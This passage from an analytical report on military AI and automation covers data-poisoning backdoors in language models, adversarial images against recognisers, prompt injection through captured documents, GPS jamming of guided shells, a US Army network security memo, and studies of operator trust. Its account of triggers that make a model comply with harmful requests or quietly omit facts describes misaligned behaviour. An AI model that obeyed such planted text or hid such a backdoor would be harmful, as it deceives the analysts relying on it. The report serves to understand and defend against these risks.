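The team then gave the models 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to poison any model reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

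In *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

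These results only partly apply to military systems. Gibberish is easy to notice, and an enemy would probably prefer a subtler failure, such as a model leaving one ship out of a summary. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and notes that earlier researchers found some complex attacks harder to achieve. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic pre-release safety training, so they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a working product.

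Attackers also need access to the training data, and according to Anthropic this limits them more than the number of documents required. A force that uses a commercial language model inherits any bad data the developer collected from the web. Outsiders have much less access to the data for a recogniser trained on the force's own drone video, although an enemy could try to infiltrate the contractors who label the images. The figure of 250 documents may not apply to such a recogniser, because the study covered only language models. But the study does show that training data isn't necessarily safe just because only a tiny share of it is bad.

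### Inputs made to mislead a model

An enemy can also change the model's input without altering the model itself. A recogniser computes its scores from thousands of pixels, so changes too slight for a person to notice can add up if they all shift the scores in the same direction. The vehicle in the earlier example scored 4 as a tank, 1 as a truck and 0 as a car, which gave "tank" a confidence of 94 per cent. If altered pixels lower the tank score to 2 and raise the truck score to 3, the screen shows "truck" with a confidence of about 71 per cent.

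An attacker in a laboratory may know the model's parameters and control every pixel. An army in the field usually has neither advantage, and its paint or netting has to work from different distances and angles, through dust, and on sensors it may not know about. Success on digital images is therefore weak evidence that the same method would hide a real tank. But an enemy that captures a drone may be able to study the model inside it, and cruder decoys can work without studying the model.

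An enemy can mislead a language model with a sentence in a captured document or on a web page. The model receives the user's request and the document as one stretch of text, and it may treat words in the document as an instruction. The analyst then gets a summary that looks normal but omits something. A model can make the same omission without enemy interference, just as a recogniser can mislabel an unfamiliar vehicle that nobody has disguised. In both cases the analyst needs a separate source to check the output, such as the original document or a different kind of sensor.

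### Jamming, spoofing and the Excalibur shell

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. Spoofing those signals can be worse than jamming them, because the receiver keeps reporting a position. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that Russian equipment in Kaliningrad jammed and spoofed the signals in November 2026 and affected the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.

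Many guided weapons have a partial substitute for GPS. The American JDAM kit, which turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, carries an inertial system that estimates the bomb's position from its own movements. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, gives public accuracy figures of about 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres without it. Yet some JDAMs in Ukraine missed by about three-quarters of a mile. Jamming alone shouldn't cause so large a miss if the aircraft gives the bomb a good starting position, so spoofing, a poor handover from the aircraft or wrong coordinates may have contributed.

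Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS and an inertial system, without AI. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported in 2014 that one version had an estimated reliability of 97 per cent in operational tests, against a requirement of 90 per cent. In Ukraine, however, the shell was used against an enemy that was trying to defeat its guidance.

Published accounts agree that its hit rate collapsed but differ on how fast:

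- A Washington Post report in the Sun Journal puts the rate at more than 50 per cent in early 2023 and below 10 per cent some months later.
- New York Times figures in the Kyiv Post run from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent that August, from a study of nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts.
- Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told Congress that the rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent after six weeks, and credited the example to Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI.

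The slower decline has better support, because the Ukrainian assessment rested on direct observation of where shells landed. The six-week figure could still be accurate for one sector. Both newspapers relied on confidential reports, so outsiders cannot check the counts. According to the Ukrainian study, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and many of those went unobserved, which makes the later hit rates less certain. If observers had seen only 50 shells and 3 hits in August, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent, which is still far below 55 per cent.

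The reported cost figures fit less well. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, a little over sixfold, but a fall in the success rate from 55 to 6 per cent should have raised it about ninefold at a constant price per shell. The percentages are therefore better taken as evidence of a very large drop than as exact measurements.

Jamming is the most likely main cause of the decline, and it is the cause given in the Ukrainian assessment. But guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. The Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have entered wrong coordinates or heights, or skipped steps in programming the shell. Even after thousands of shots, it is hard to say how much of the decline the enemy caused.

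Two artillery commanders told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2024), that Ukraine had stopped using the shells. The low hit rate was a good reason to stop, but crews also disliked the special calculations and programming that each shell required. According to the Ukrainian assessment, they had largely stopped using them even before the United States halted deliveries. Russian jamming covers cone-shaped areas, so some of the shells would presumably have worked elsewhere. Giving them up outside those areas would count as disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but a crew that cannot tell where the jamming ends can hardly limit the shells to places where they work. One commander said that his unit had stopped in early 2023, when the average hit rate was still around half. The jamming may have reached his sector early, or his unit may have given up too soon.

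Ukraine kept using the JDAM, although its hit rate also fell within weeks of its introduction in February 2023. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version that May. The rate dropped again in July but stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year. Fast repairs matter because crews may not wait for them. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said of soldiers sent another disappointing weapon that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". Three shots are a poor test because a weapon that hits half the time will still miss all three for one crew in eight, compared with about five crews in six for a weapon that hits 6 per cent of the time.

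Weapons can also become more resistant to jamming, which makes old opinions about jamming unreliable. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* describes an analysis of satellite images by journalists at Texty.org.ua. In one area in 2025, Russian guided bombs hit the tree lines where Ukrainian troops shelter 1.3 times as often as random strikes would have. In another area in 2026, they did so about 2 to 3.5 times as often. The areas differ, so changes in tactics or targets may explain part of the increase. The researchers attribute much of it to antennas that better separate satellite signals from jamming, as Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) also reported. One soldier recalled that in 2024 and 2025 "you could go to sleep" during such an attack. Soldiers who still did so in 2026 were trusting Ukraine's jammers too much.

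New hardware takes longer. *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test* (Molinelli, 2025) describes a version of the shell with its own target sensor. According to Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*, the US Army is also paying for a different shell that should stay precise without GPS, but it does not expect a first usable version until fiscal 2030.

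### The Army's memo on its command network

Supply-chain tampering and intrusion are harder to document than jamming, because successful attackers leave little trace. The best recent military evidence is of security weaknesses that no one is known to have exploited. In 2025 the US Army began testing a prototype, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders and can run AI applications. A team led by Anduril and including Palantir and Microsoft is building it.

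On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, signed an internal memo calling for the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) carries Reuters' account of the main findings:

- Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever the user's clearance.
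- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment.

Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes a passage about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight. These were ordinary security gaps that had little to do with AI. The vulnerability counts are also a rough guide to danger, since a scanner can flag code that no attacker could exploit. The missing log was probably the worst gap for anyone trying to explain a failure. If a unit's position had disappeared from the map, investigators could not have told whether a spy, a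 careless user or a bug had removed it.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the process of finding and reducing such risks. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that Luckey, Anduril's founder, said the company had since turned on features its software already had. If so, the repair was easy, but the Army had been trying out a network with its protections switched off. The builders and the customer who gave these assurances all had an interest in the programme's success.

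Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the network, and that security teams kept scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command also assessed the platform's defences during testing. Some security measures created problems. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login.

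In July 2026 the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called it "functional but not optimized". These steps address much of the memo, though scans are better at finding known kinds of weakness than at finding a change that a skilled enemy has hidden.

### Telling an attack from a fault

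During the Army's exercise at Fort Irwin, California, that July, some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connectivity problems. A jammed link could have looked the same on their tablets. Operators often see only the last effect in a long chain of causes, and an enemy can interfere at almost any point in that chain.

The pattern of failures can help distinguish interference from ordinary faults. Jamming tends to affect different kinds of receiver within one area and stop outside it, whereas a coding error can appear wherever the software is used. Spoofing may cause the GPS position to disagree with an inertial estimate or a visible landmark. A failure during an enemy attack is weaker evidence of interference than it seems, because crews also work their equipment hardest then, which makes ordinary faults more likely.

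It is harder to establish whether someone intended a failure than what caused it. Replaying a camera's recording on another vehicle may show that the model is at fault, but not whether somebody poisoned it, because an accidental gap in the training data would also affect every copy of the model. Engineers would have to trace where the data came from, which they can do only if someone kept records before the failure.

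### One anomaly, three choices

Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel told Axios that during recent NGC2 testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The published account does not name the application or give the outcome. If the application showed commanders where friendly vehicles were, a commander who had to decide what to do would have three choices, each with different consequences if the commander guessed wrong about whether it was compromised.

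| | The application is sound | It has an ordinary fault | An enemy controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | The unit loses nothing | Commanders may act on wrong positions | The enemy can falsify positions at the worst moment and perhaps reach other applications |
| **Switch off** | The unit loses its picture of the battle for nothing | The errors stop, but so does the picture | The intrusion stops spreading, but the unit is blind |
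| **Fall back to radio reports and a paper map** | The picture becomes slower and less complete | The unit has a slow picture free of that fault | The unit has a slow picture that the enemy cannot alter through the application |

An example with invented numbers, ignoring ordinary faults, shows how the choice depends on preparation. Let *q* be the probability that an enemy controls the application. Suppose that continuing to use it does 100 points of harm if an enemy controls it and none otherwise, so the average harm is 100*q*. Switching off does 20 points of harm in either case. Falling back to the map does 5 points of harm for a unit that has practised and 15 for one that has not. The practised unit should stop using the application once *q* is above 5 per cent, but the unpractised one should carry on until *q* reaches 15 per cent. The amount of harm also changes by the hour, since losing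 the picture during an attack is much worse than losing it in camp.

Some soldiers at Fort Irwin kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets, which happened to give them a fallback. That habit may fade as they become more skilled, and older equipment is also disappearing. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a corps based at Fort Hood became the first unit to drop an older network for NGC2 under a new fielding process. Retiring an old network removes some of its weaknesses, but it also takes away a substitute that crews already know how to use.

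Automatic quarantine isolates an application before any commander has seen the evidence. This is sensible when an intruder could spread within seconds, but an enemy who learns to trigger the alarm could shut down a sound application without controlling it.

### Does an enemy gain from doubt alone?

Doubt itself can help an enemy, because a force loses the benefit of a sound system when its operators don't trust it enough to use it. Anyone who can create doubt more easily than damage therefore has a reason to do so.

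Occasional jamming could lead crews to give up a guided weapon that still outperforms unguided fire. Suppose a guided shell hits 60 per cent of the time on clear days and 6 per cent on jammed days, while unguided fire hits 30 per cent of the time. If the enemy jams one day in five, crews who use the guided shell every day hit 49 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for crews who give it up. Of the 30-point drop from the clear-day rate to the unguided rate, jamming accounts for about 11 points and the crews' doubt for the other 19. Crews would do better to keep firing the guided shell unless the enemy jams on more than 56 per cent of days. If they could recognise the jammed days and switch to unguided fire only then, they would hit 54 per cent of the time.

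An enemy gains much less from operators' doubt when the fallback is nearly as good as the system, or when crews can check the system quickly. Doubt can even hurt an enemy who has already planted a backdoor in the model. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who needs the backdoor to stay hidden. Such an attacker wants operators to keep trusting the model, because an operator who starts double-checking its answers may uncover the attack.

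The claim is therefore plausible under certain conditions, but the evidence from the field is thin. Excalibur's crews were mostly reacting to a real loss of accuracy. The American HIMARS rocket launcher provides slightly better evidence. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had made it "completely ineffective", although Kyiv still considered its rockets effective and reported that jamming could make them miss by 50 feet or more. The official's opinion of HIMARS may have fallen further than its performance, but one remark does not establish that units stopped firing the rockets or that Russia intended to discredit them.

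Defenders can also take the claim too far by treating every doubt as help for the enemy. Luckey said that whoever leaked the NGC2 memo had acted in bad faith. Even if that was true, the Army's own technology officer had raised the doubts, and Anduril didn't deny the problems but said it had since fixed them.

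## How operators' trust changes after a failure

Researchers have mostly used laboratory and online experiments to study how trust changes after a failure. They give people a machine that makes errors, ask how much they trust it, and record how often they follow its advice. The results appear to conflict. In some experiments, seeing a machine make a mistake leads people to abandon it, even though it would have helped them. In others, people follow wrong advice that they could have checked. Their responses depend largely on whether they noticed the errors and how well they could do the task themselves.

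### What people say and what they do

Most experimenters measure trust by asking people to rate it, either with one number after each task or with a questionnaire at the end. They measure reliance from behaviour, such as how often people accept the machine's answer or take over by hand.

Operators' ratings of trust and their use of automation often move together. In 1996 Muir and Moray reported a high correlation between the two. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

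But people who report similar trust can behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same aircraft-identification task earlier. Average trust in AI was almost equal, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet after receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often as the public did. One possible reason is that the questionnaire measured trust in AI in general, while the task involved one particular aid.

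It is also unclear what a rating of trust measures. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI model's assessments of 15 skin lesions. After each one, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and they struggled to tell the three apart. A fall in stated trust may therefore reflect little more than a lower estimate of *p*, the probability that the system is right. If so, researchers can compare the rating with the system's record, but they learn little about whether the person will use the system.

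### Faults in a simulated plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known early experiment on trust after a fault in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or through automatic controllers, which did not use AI in today's sense. The experimenters introduced faults and observed how trust changed. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on four experiments with such a plant, reports that both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Trust was therefore still recovering after a brief fault had ended and the plant was working normally.

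Lee and Moray described this with an equation in which trust depends on its value a moment earlier, how well the plant is performing, and whether a fault has occurred. Adding older values of trust did not improve the fit. The equation still allows a fault to have a lasting effect, because each value of trust carries over part of the one before. If 80 per cent of any loss remains from one trial to the next, a fault that lowers trust by 20 points leaves it 16 points down after one trial, about 13 after two and about 7 after five.

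In the dissertation's second experiment, whether people used the controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Suppose a fault cuts two operators' trust from 80 to 62 on a scale of 100, and each relies on whichever they have more confidence in, themselves or the controllers. The one whose self-confidence is 50 will leave the controllers on, and the one whose self-confidence is 70 will take over. A force that counted only how many crews switched a system off would miss the first operator's loss of trust.

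### A model of gains and losses

Guo and Yang (2020) offer a simpler model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* represents a person's good experiences with a system and *b* the bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to *b*.

Suppose a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3. These weights are illustrative, since Guo and Yang estimate a separate pair for each person. The table shows two operators who start with trust of 0.80, one with little experience of the system (*a* = 8, *b* = 2) and one with ten times as much (*a* = 80, *b* = 20).

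| | Little experience | Much experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| After 4 successes | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| After 8 successes | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| After 12 successes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The failure hardly lowers the experienced operator's trust, although both operators need 12 successes to return to their earlier level of trust. If *t* is trust before the failure, the number of successes needed is 3*t*/(1 − *t*). This is 3 when *t* is 0.50 and 27 when *t* is 0.90, so trust takes longer to recover when it was higher before the failure.

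The same arithmetic helps explain why soldiers may throw a new weapon aside after three tries, as William LaPlante said they do. Three failures in a row cut trust from 0.80 to 0.29 for a soldier who starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, but only to 0.68 for one who starts with *a* = 40 and *b* = 10.

In the model, trust eventually settles at *r*/(*r* + 3(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of tasks the system gets right. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time ends up with trust of 0.75, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time with 0.44. A system would have to be right about 92 per cent of the time to hold trust at 0.80. People who weight failures this heavily will undertrust any imperfect system, if a trust rating of 0.75 means they expect it to be right three times in four.

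Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in an earlier experiment. The participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, but could see the display for only one task at a time. An automatic detector, set to be 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, warned them of threats. They completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust in the detector after each one. For most people, a failure affected trust more than a success did.

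The model used a person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that and the other participants' data to predict the person's remaining ratings. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an equation of Lee and Moray's type. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang adapted the other models to use only the detector's record of success and failure.

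The model did not fit every participant. Some participants' ratings swung widely, and four reported very low trust almost throughout, so no single pair of weights would describe a whole unit. The model also assumes that the system's ability stays constant and that the user learns at once whether the system was right, and neither assumption is safe for a recogniser used in war.

In the model, the order of events also makes no difference to trust. A failure followed by 12 successes leaves the same trust as 12 successes followed by a failure. Real operators may not behave this way, and Ventura and colleagues cite earlier evidence that first impressions can anchor later judgements. Even if the model is right about trust, an early failure can do more lasting damage than a late one by changing reliance. An operator who switches the system off after the first failure will not see the 12 successes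 that would have restored trust.

Trust can still grow overall even when each failure lowers it more than each success raises it. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues (2021) as finding that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. Kalluri gives two different counts of the studies it covers, so the figure needs checking against the original. In Kalluri's own simulation, the overall ratio of losses to gains was only 0.07 to 0.55, partly because the simulated teams could repair trust. The frequency of failures also matters. Under the weights above, a system that is 90 per cent reliable adds 90 to *a* and only 30 to *b* over 100 tasks. In Kalluri's simulation, the team with the highest trust had a robot that succeeded at only a third of its tasks. This result comes from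 a program and not from real people, so it shows only that such overtrust is possible under the program's rules.

People can also lose trust in a system without seeing it fail. *TIP* (2023) extends the model to teams, with each person adjusting their trust in a robot after comparing it with a teammate's. It assumes that teammates report their trust honestly. In a unit where people expect blame for criticising equipment or reporting a mistake, the loss of trust might spread more slowly than the model predicts, or only among friends.

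### Errors that people notice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. In their studies, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen its errors, were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform the person, and their reaction was a case of disuse because they rejected the better forecaster.

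An error can reduce trust even when someone corrects it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a simulated course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of those an AI assistant caught the mistake. Although every participant ended up with a valid schedule, participants had less trust in advisers who had made the mistake and were less willing to use them again. Catching the error did not significantly increase trust in the AI assistant.

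A person made the error in this experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. But it supports the older finding that people react to the errors they see as well as to the final result. If the same holds for weapons, a near miss could lower a crew's trust, and the crew might give the safeguards little credit for working.

People may learn very little from experience when they cannot see errors. Ventura and colleagues never told their participants which lesions were cancerous, and the match between participants' trust and the model's performance did not improve over the 15 cases. An analyst who labels vehicles in drone video and seldom learns what they really were is in a similar position. Guo and Yang's participants, by contrast, could learn the outcome of every trial.

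In the *a*/(*a* + *b*) model, unnoticed errors can keep trust high. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 tasks, and an operator starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. If the operator notices all 10 errors, trust ends at 0.75. If the operator notices only one and counts the other nine as successes, trust rises to 0.96, even though the operator reacts just as strongly to the error he or she noticed.

Both trust and distrust can sustain themselves. Muir and Moray found that operators monitor automation less when they trust it more. They are therefore also likely to miss more of its errors, which leaves them with no reason to monitor it more. An operator who distrusts the machine and does everything by hand never sees it succeed.

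A system that errs often enough for people to notice may keep them more alert than one that hardly ever errs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The less accurate aid isn't necessarily safer, because it makes more errors and an alert operator may not catch enough of them to compensate.

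### Easy errors, false alarms and misses

Some errors damage trust more than others. In two studies by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), people searched for targets with an automated aid that sometimes made errors. For some people, the aid made errors on easy trials, where they could readily find the target themselves, and for others it made errors only on difficult trials. Those who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they most needed help.

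Distrusting a machine on hard tasks because it failed an easy one is reasonable if the same things are hard for machines and people. A new lookout who cannot see a large ship in daylight will probably miss a small boat at night. But a trained model may mislabel an obvious truck because of snow and still recognise a vehicle that a human could barely make out. An operator who saw the first error would be wrong to ignore the model on harder images, or to assume that it is better at them, since only tests can establish what it does well.

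False alarms should make operators slower to act when the alarm sounds, and misses should make them check the raw data more often when it is silent. If trust were specific enough, each kind of error would affect only one of these habits.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had students do a tracking task while an automatic aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to misses mainly made the students less willing to assume all was well when it was silent. An aid prone to false alarms made them less willing to rely on either its alarms or its silence, and it hurt overall performance more. Students who had learned to doubt the alarms apparently came to doubt the silence too, although a system that gives too many alarms may miss very little.

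The evidence is mixed. Madhavan and colleagues found that misses and false alarms had similar effects when both occurred on easy trials. When their effects do differ, part of the reason could be that false alarms are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts the operator, who then looks and finds nothing, but a miss may pass unnoticed unless the target was obvious or did some damage. When threats are rare, most alarms are also false even if the detector is good, so operators have far more occasions to doubt an alarm than to doubt the absence of one.

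The errors that lower trust most are not always the most dangerous ones. A warship's crew may come to distrust a radar after 30 false alarms in a night, yet never learn that it missed a drone that passed harmlessly. If designers raise the alarm threshold to regain the crew's trust, the radar will usually miss more threats.

### Following wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for automation bias in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The experiment had four steps:

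1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's, and practised five times with feedback.
2. In ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden.
3. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the recommendation was right or wrong at random.
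4. They kept their first answer or changed it.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to how well tested the algorithm was, while those with more trust followed the well-tested version more often.

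People were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to change their answers in harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. This fits the idea that time pressure and workload make people depend more on a machine, though the harder rounds always came last, so fatigue or habit may have contributed. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it also measures ability.

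Participants who changed their answers were not necessarily biased. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is right half the time should follow an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, but someone who is right 80 per cent of the time should usually keep their own answer. Many participants scored close to chance, so they had good reason to follow an adviser they believed was better. They did not know that its advice was wrong about half the time.

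Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with the West Point cadets in 2025 and separated right advice from wrong. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

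The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This is some evidence that the cadets' reliance was better calibrated, since testing is a better reason to follow advice than the fact that it comes from a machine.

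Training may have caused the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but this is less clear. The academy selects its cadets, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment should have removed some of the effect of skill, but five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

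Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds respectively. These figures may greatly overstate algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The comparison covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. Many of the supposed rejections may be cadets who were right from the start.

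Neither aircraft study measured trust before and after an error. They show that people sometimes make mistakes by following a machine, but not whether they would follow it again after discovering the mistake. The studies of chatbot users that Defense One described are more relevant to that question, because some people relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. They may have lost trust in the answer but accepted it to save effort.

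### From students and cadets to crews in combat

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which American military respondents trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use and supervise it. These studies reduce the worry that findings about the public don't apply to soldiers. But the cadets were volunteers who took a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. They were in no physical danger, and their mistakes could not cause the loss of an aircraft.

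Students and online participants differ from a crew in other ways that could affect trust. They usually use a system for an hour or less, whereas a crew may train on it for years, so in the *a*/(*a* + *b*) model one failure changes the crew's trust much less. They decide without a commander's orders or a teammate's opinion. They may find out at once whether the machine was right, or never find out, while a crew may learn months later from an inquiry. A participant who ignores the machine risks almost nothing, but a crew that ignores it may have no other way to see an incoming missile.

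Danger is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, noted that experiments such as Lee and Moray's took place in "benign" settings. For the US Air Force, they adapted Lee and Moray's equation to fighter pilots by adding a measure of danger and a longer memory of past faults, which differed between experienced and inexperienced pilots. They ran the model on imagined missions in which a cockpit aid failed. The results were predictions, and Raeth and Reising hoped to collect more data from real pilots in a simulated cockpit.

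It is unclear whether danger should raise or lower trust. A failure that nearly kills the crew is harder to forget than one that spoils a batch of milk in a simulation, so it may deserve a larger weight in *b*. But danger also adds to workload and leaves less time for checking, and both can make people depend on the machine more. A crew under attack may keep using a system it no longer trusts because it has nothing better.

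## Failures that injure no one

A machine can lose its crew's trust without hurting anyone. An armed robot may move without a command while nobody is in its way, or an uncrewed boat may run into another one. There is an argument that armed forces should take such events nearly as seriously as fatal ones:

1. Whether a malfunction injures anyone depends largely on circumstances, such as who is standing nearby.
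2. A harmless malfunction can therefore be as good evidence about a system's reliability as a harmful one.
3. People who see the malfunction, or hear of it, lower their trust in the system.
4. They then use the system less.

The argument combines a claim about what people should believe with a claim about what they actually believe. Trust may fall when it shouldn't, or stay high when it should fall.

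### How much depends on luck

In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, quotes a retired general who said the aircraft lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. The software apparently could not handle the change of date, a coding error that had nothing to do with AI. All six aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the code, but the same error could have killed the pilots in bad weather or in combat.

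Luck also mattered in a US Navy test in 2025. A support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat. The captain fell into the water and was rescued, but declined medical attention, according to a Reuters report by Jeans, which TRT World carried in full. The same fault could have had a different outcome if the sea had been calmer or rougher, or if the captain had hit his head.

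A few weeks later, off California, one drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat smashed into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the collision. The boats steered themselves, but the published accounts do not establish whether they used trained models.

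The collision injured nobody, partly through luck and partly because the boats were uncrewed. Engineers often make failures harmless on purpose by keeping people off the machine, testing it on an empty range or requiring a person to pull the trigger. When such a safeguard prevents harm, the lack of injuries is good evidence that the safeguard works but says little about the part that failed. Luck therefore explains the captain's escape better than it explains the lack of injuries in the collision.

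### From one failure to the whole fleet

Suppose a force has just bought a new type of drone. There is a 1 per cent chance that the type has a shared defect, which would make every unit fail on 10 per cent of its missions. If there is no shared defect, 1 unit in 100 has a bad part and fails equally often, while the others never fail. One drone then fails on its first mission and hurts nobody.

If 10,000 such fleets each send one drone on one mission, about 100 of the fleets will have the shared defect, and about 10 of those will have a failure. In each of the other 9,900, the chance of a failure is 1 in 1,000 (a 1 in 100 chance of a bad part times a 1 in 10 chance that it causes a failure), so about 10 of them will have one too. About half of all the failures therefore come from fleets with the shared defect, so a commander who sees one failure should put the probability of a shared defect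 at about 50 per cent.

| | Before the failure | After the failure | After 20 other units then fly one mission each without failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of a shared defect** | 1% | 50% | 11% |
| **Chance that another unit fails on its next mission** | 0.2% | 5% | 1.2% |

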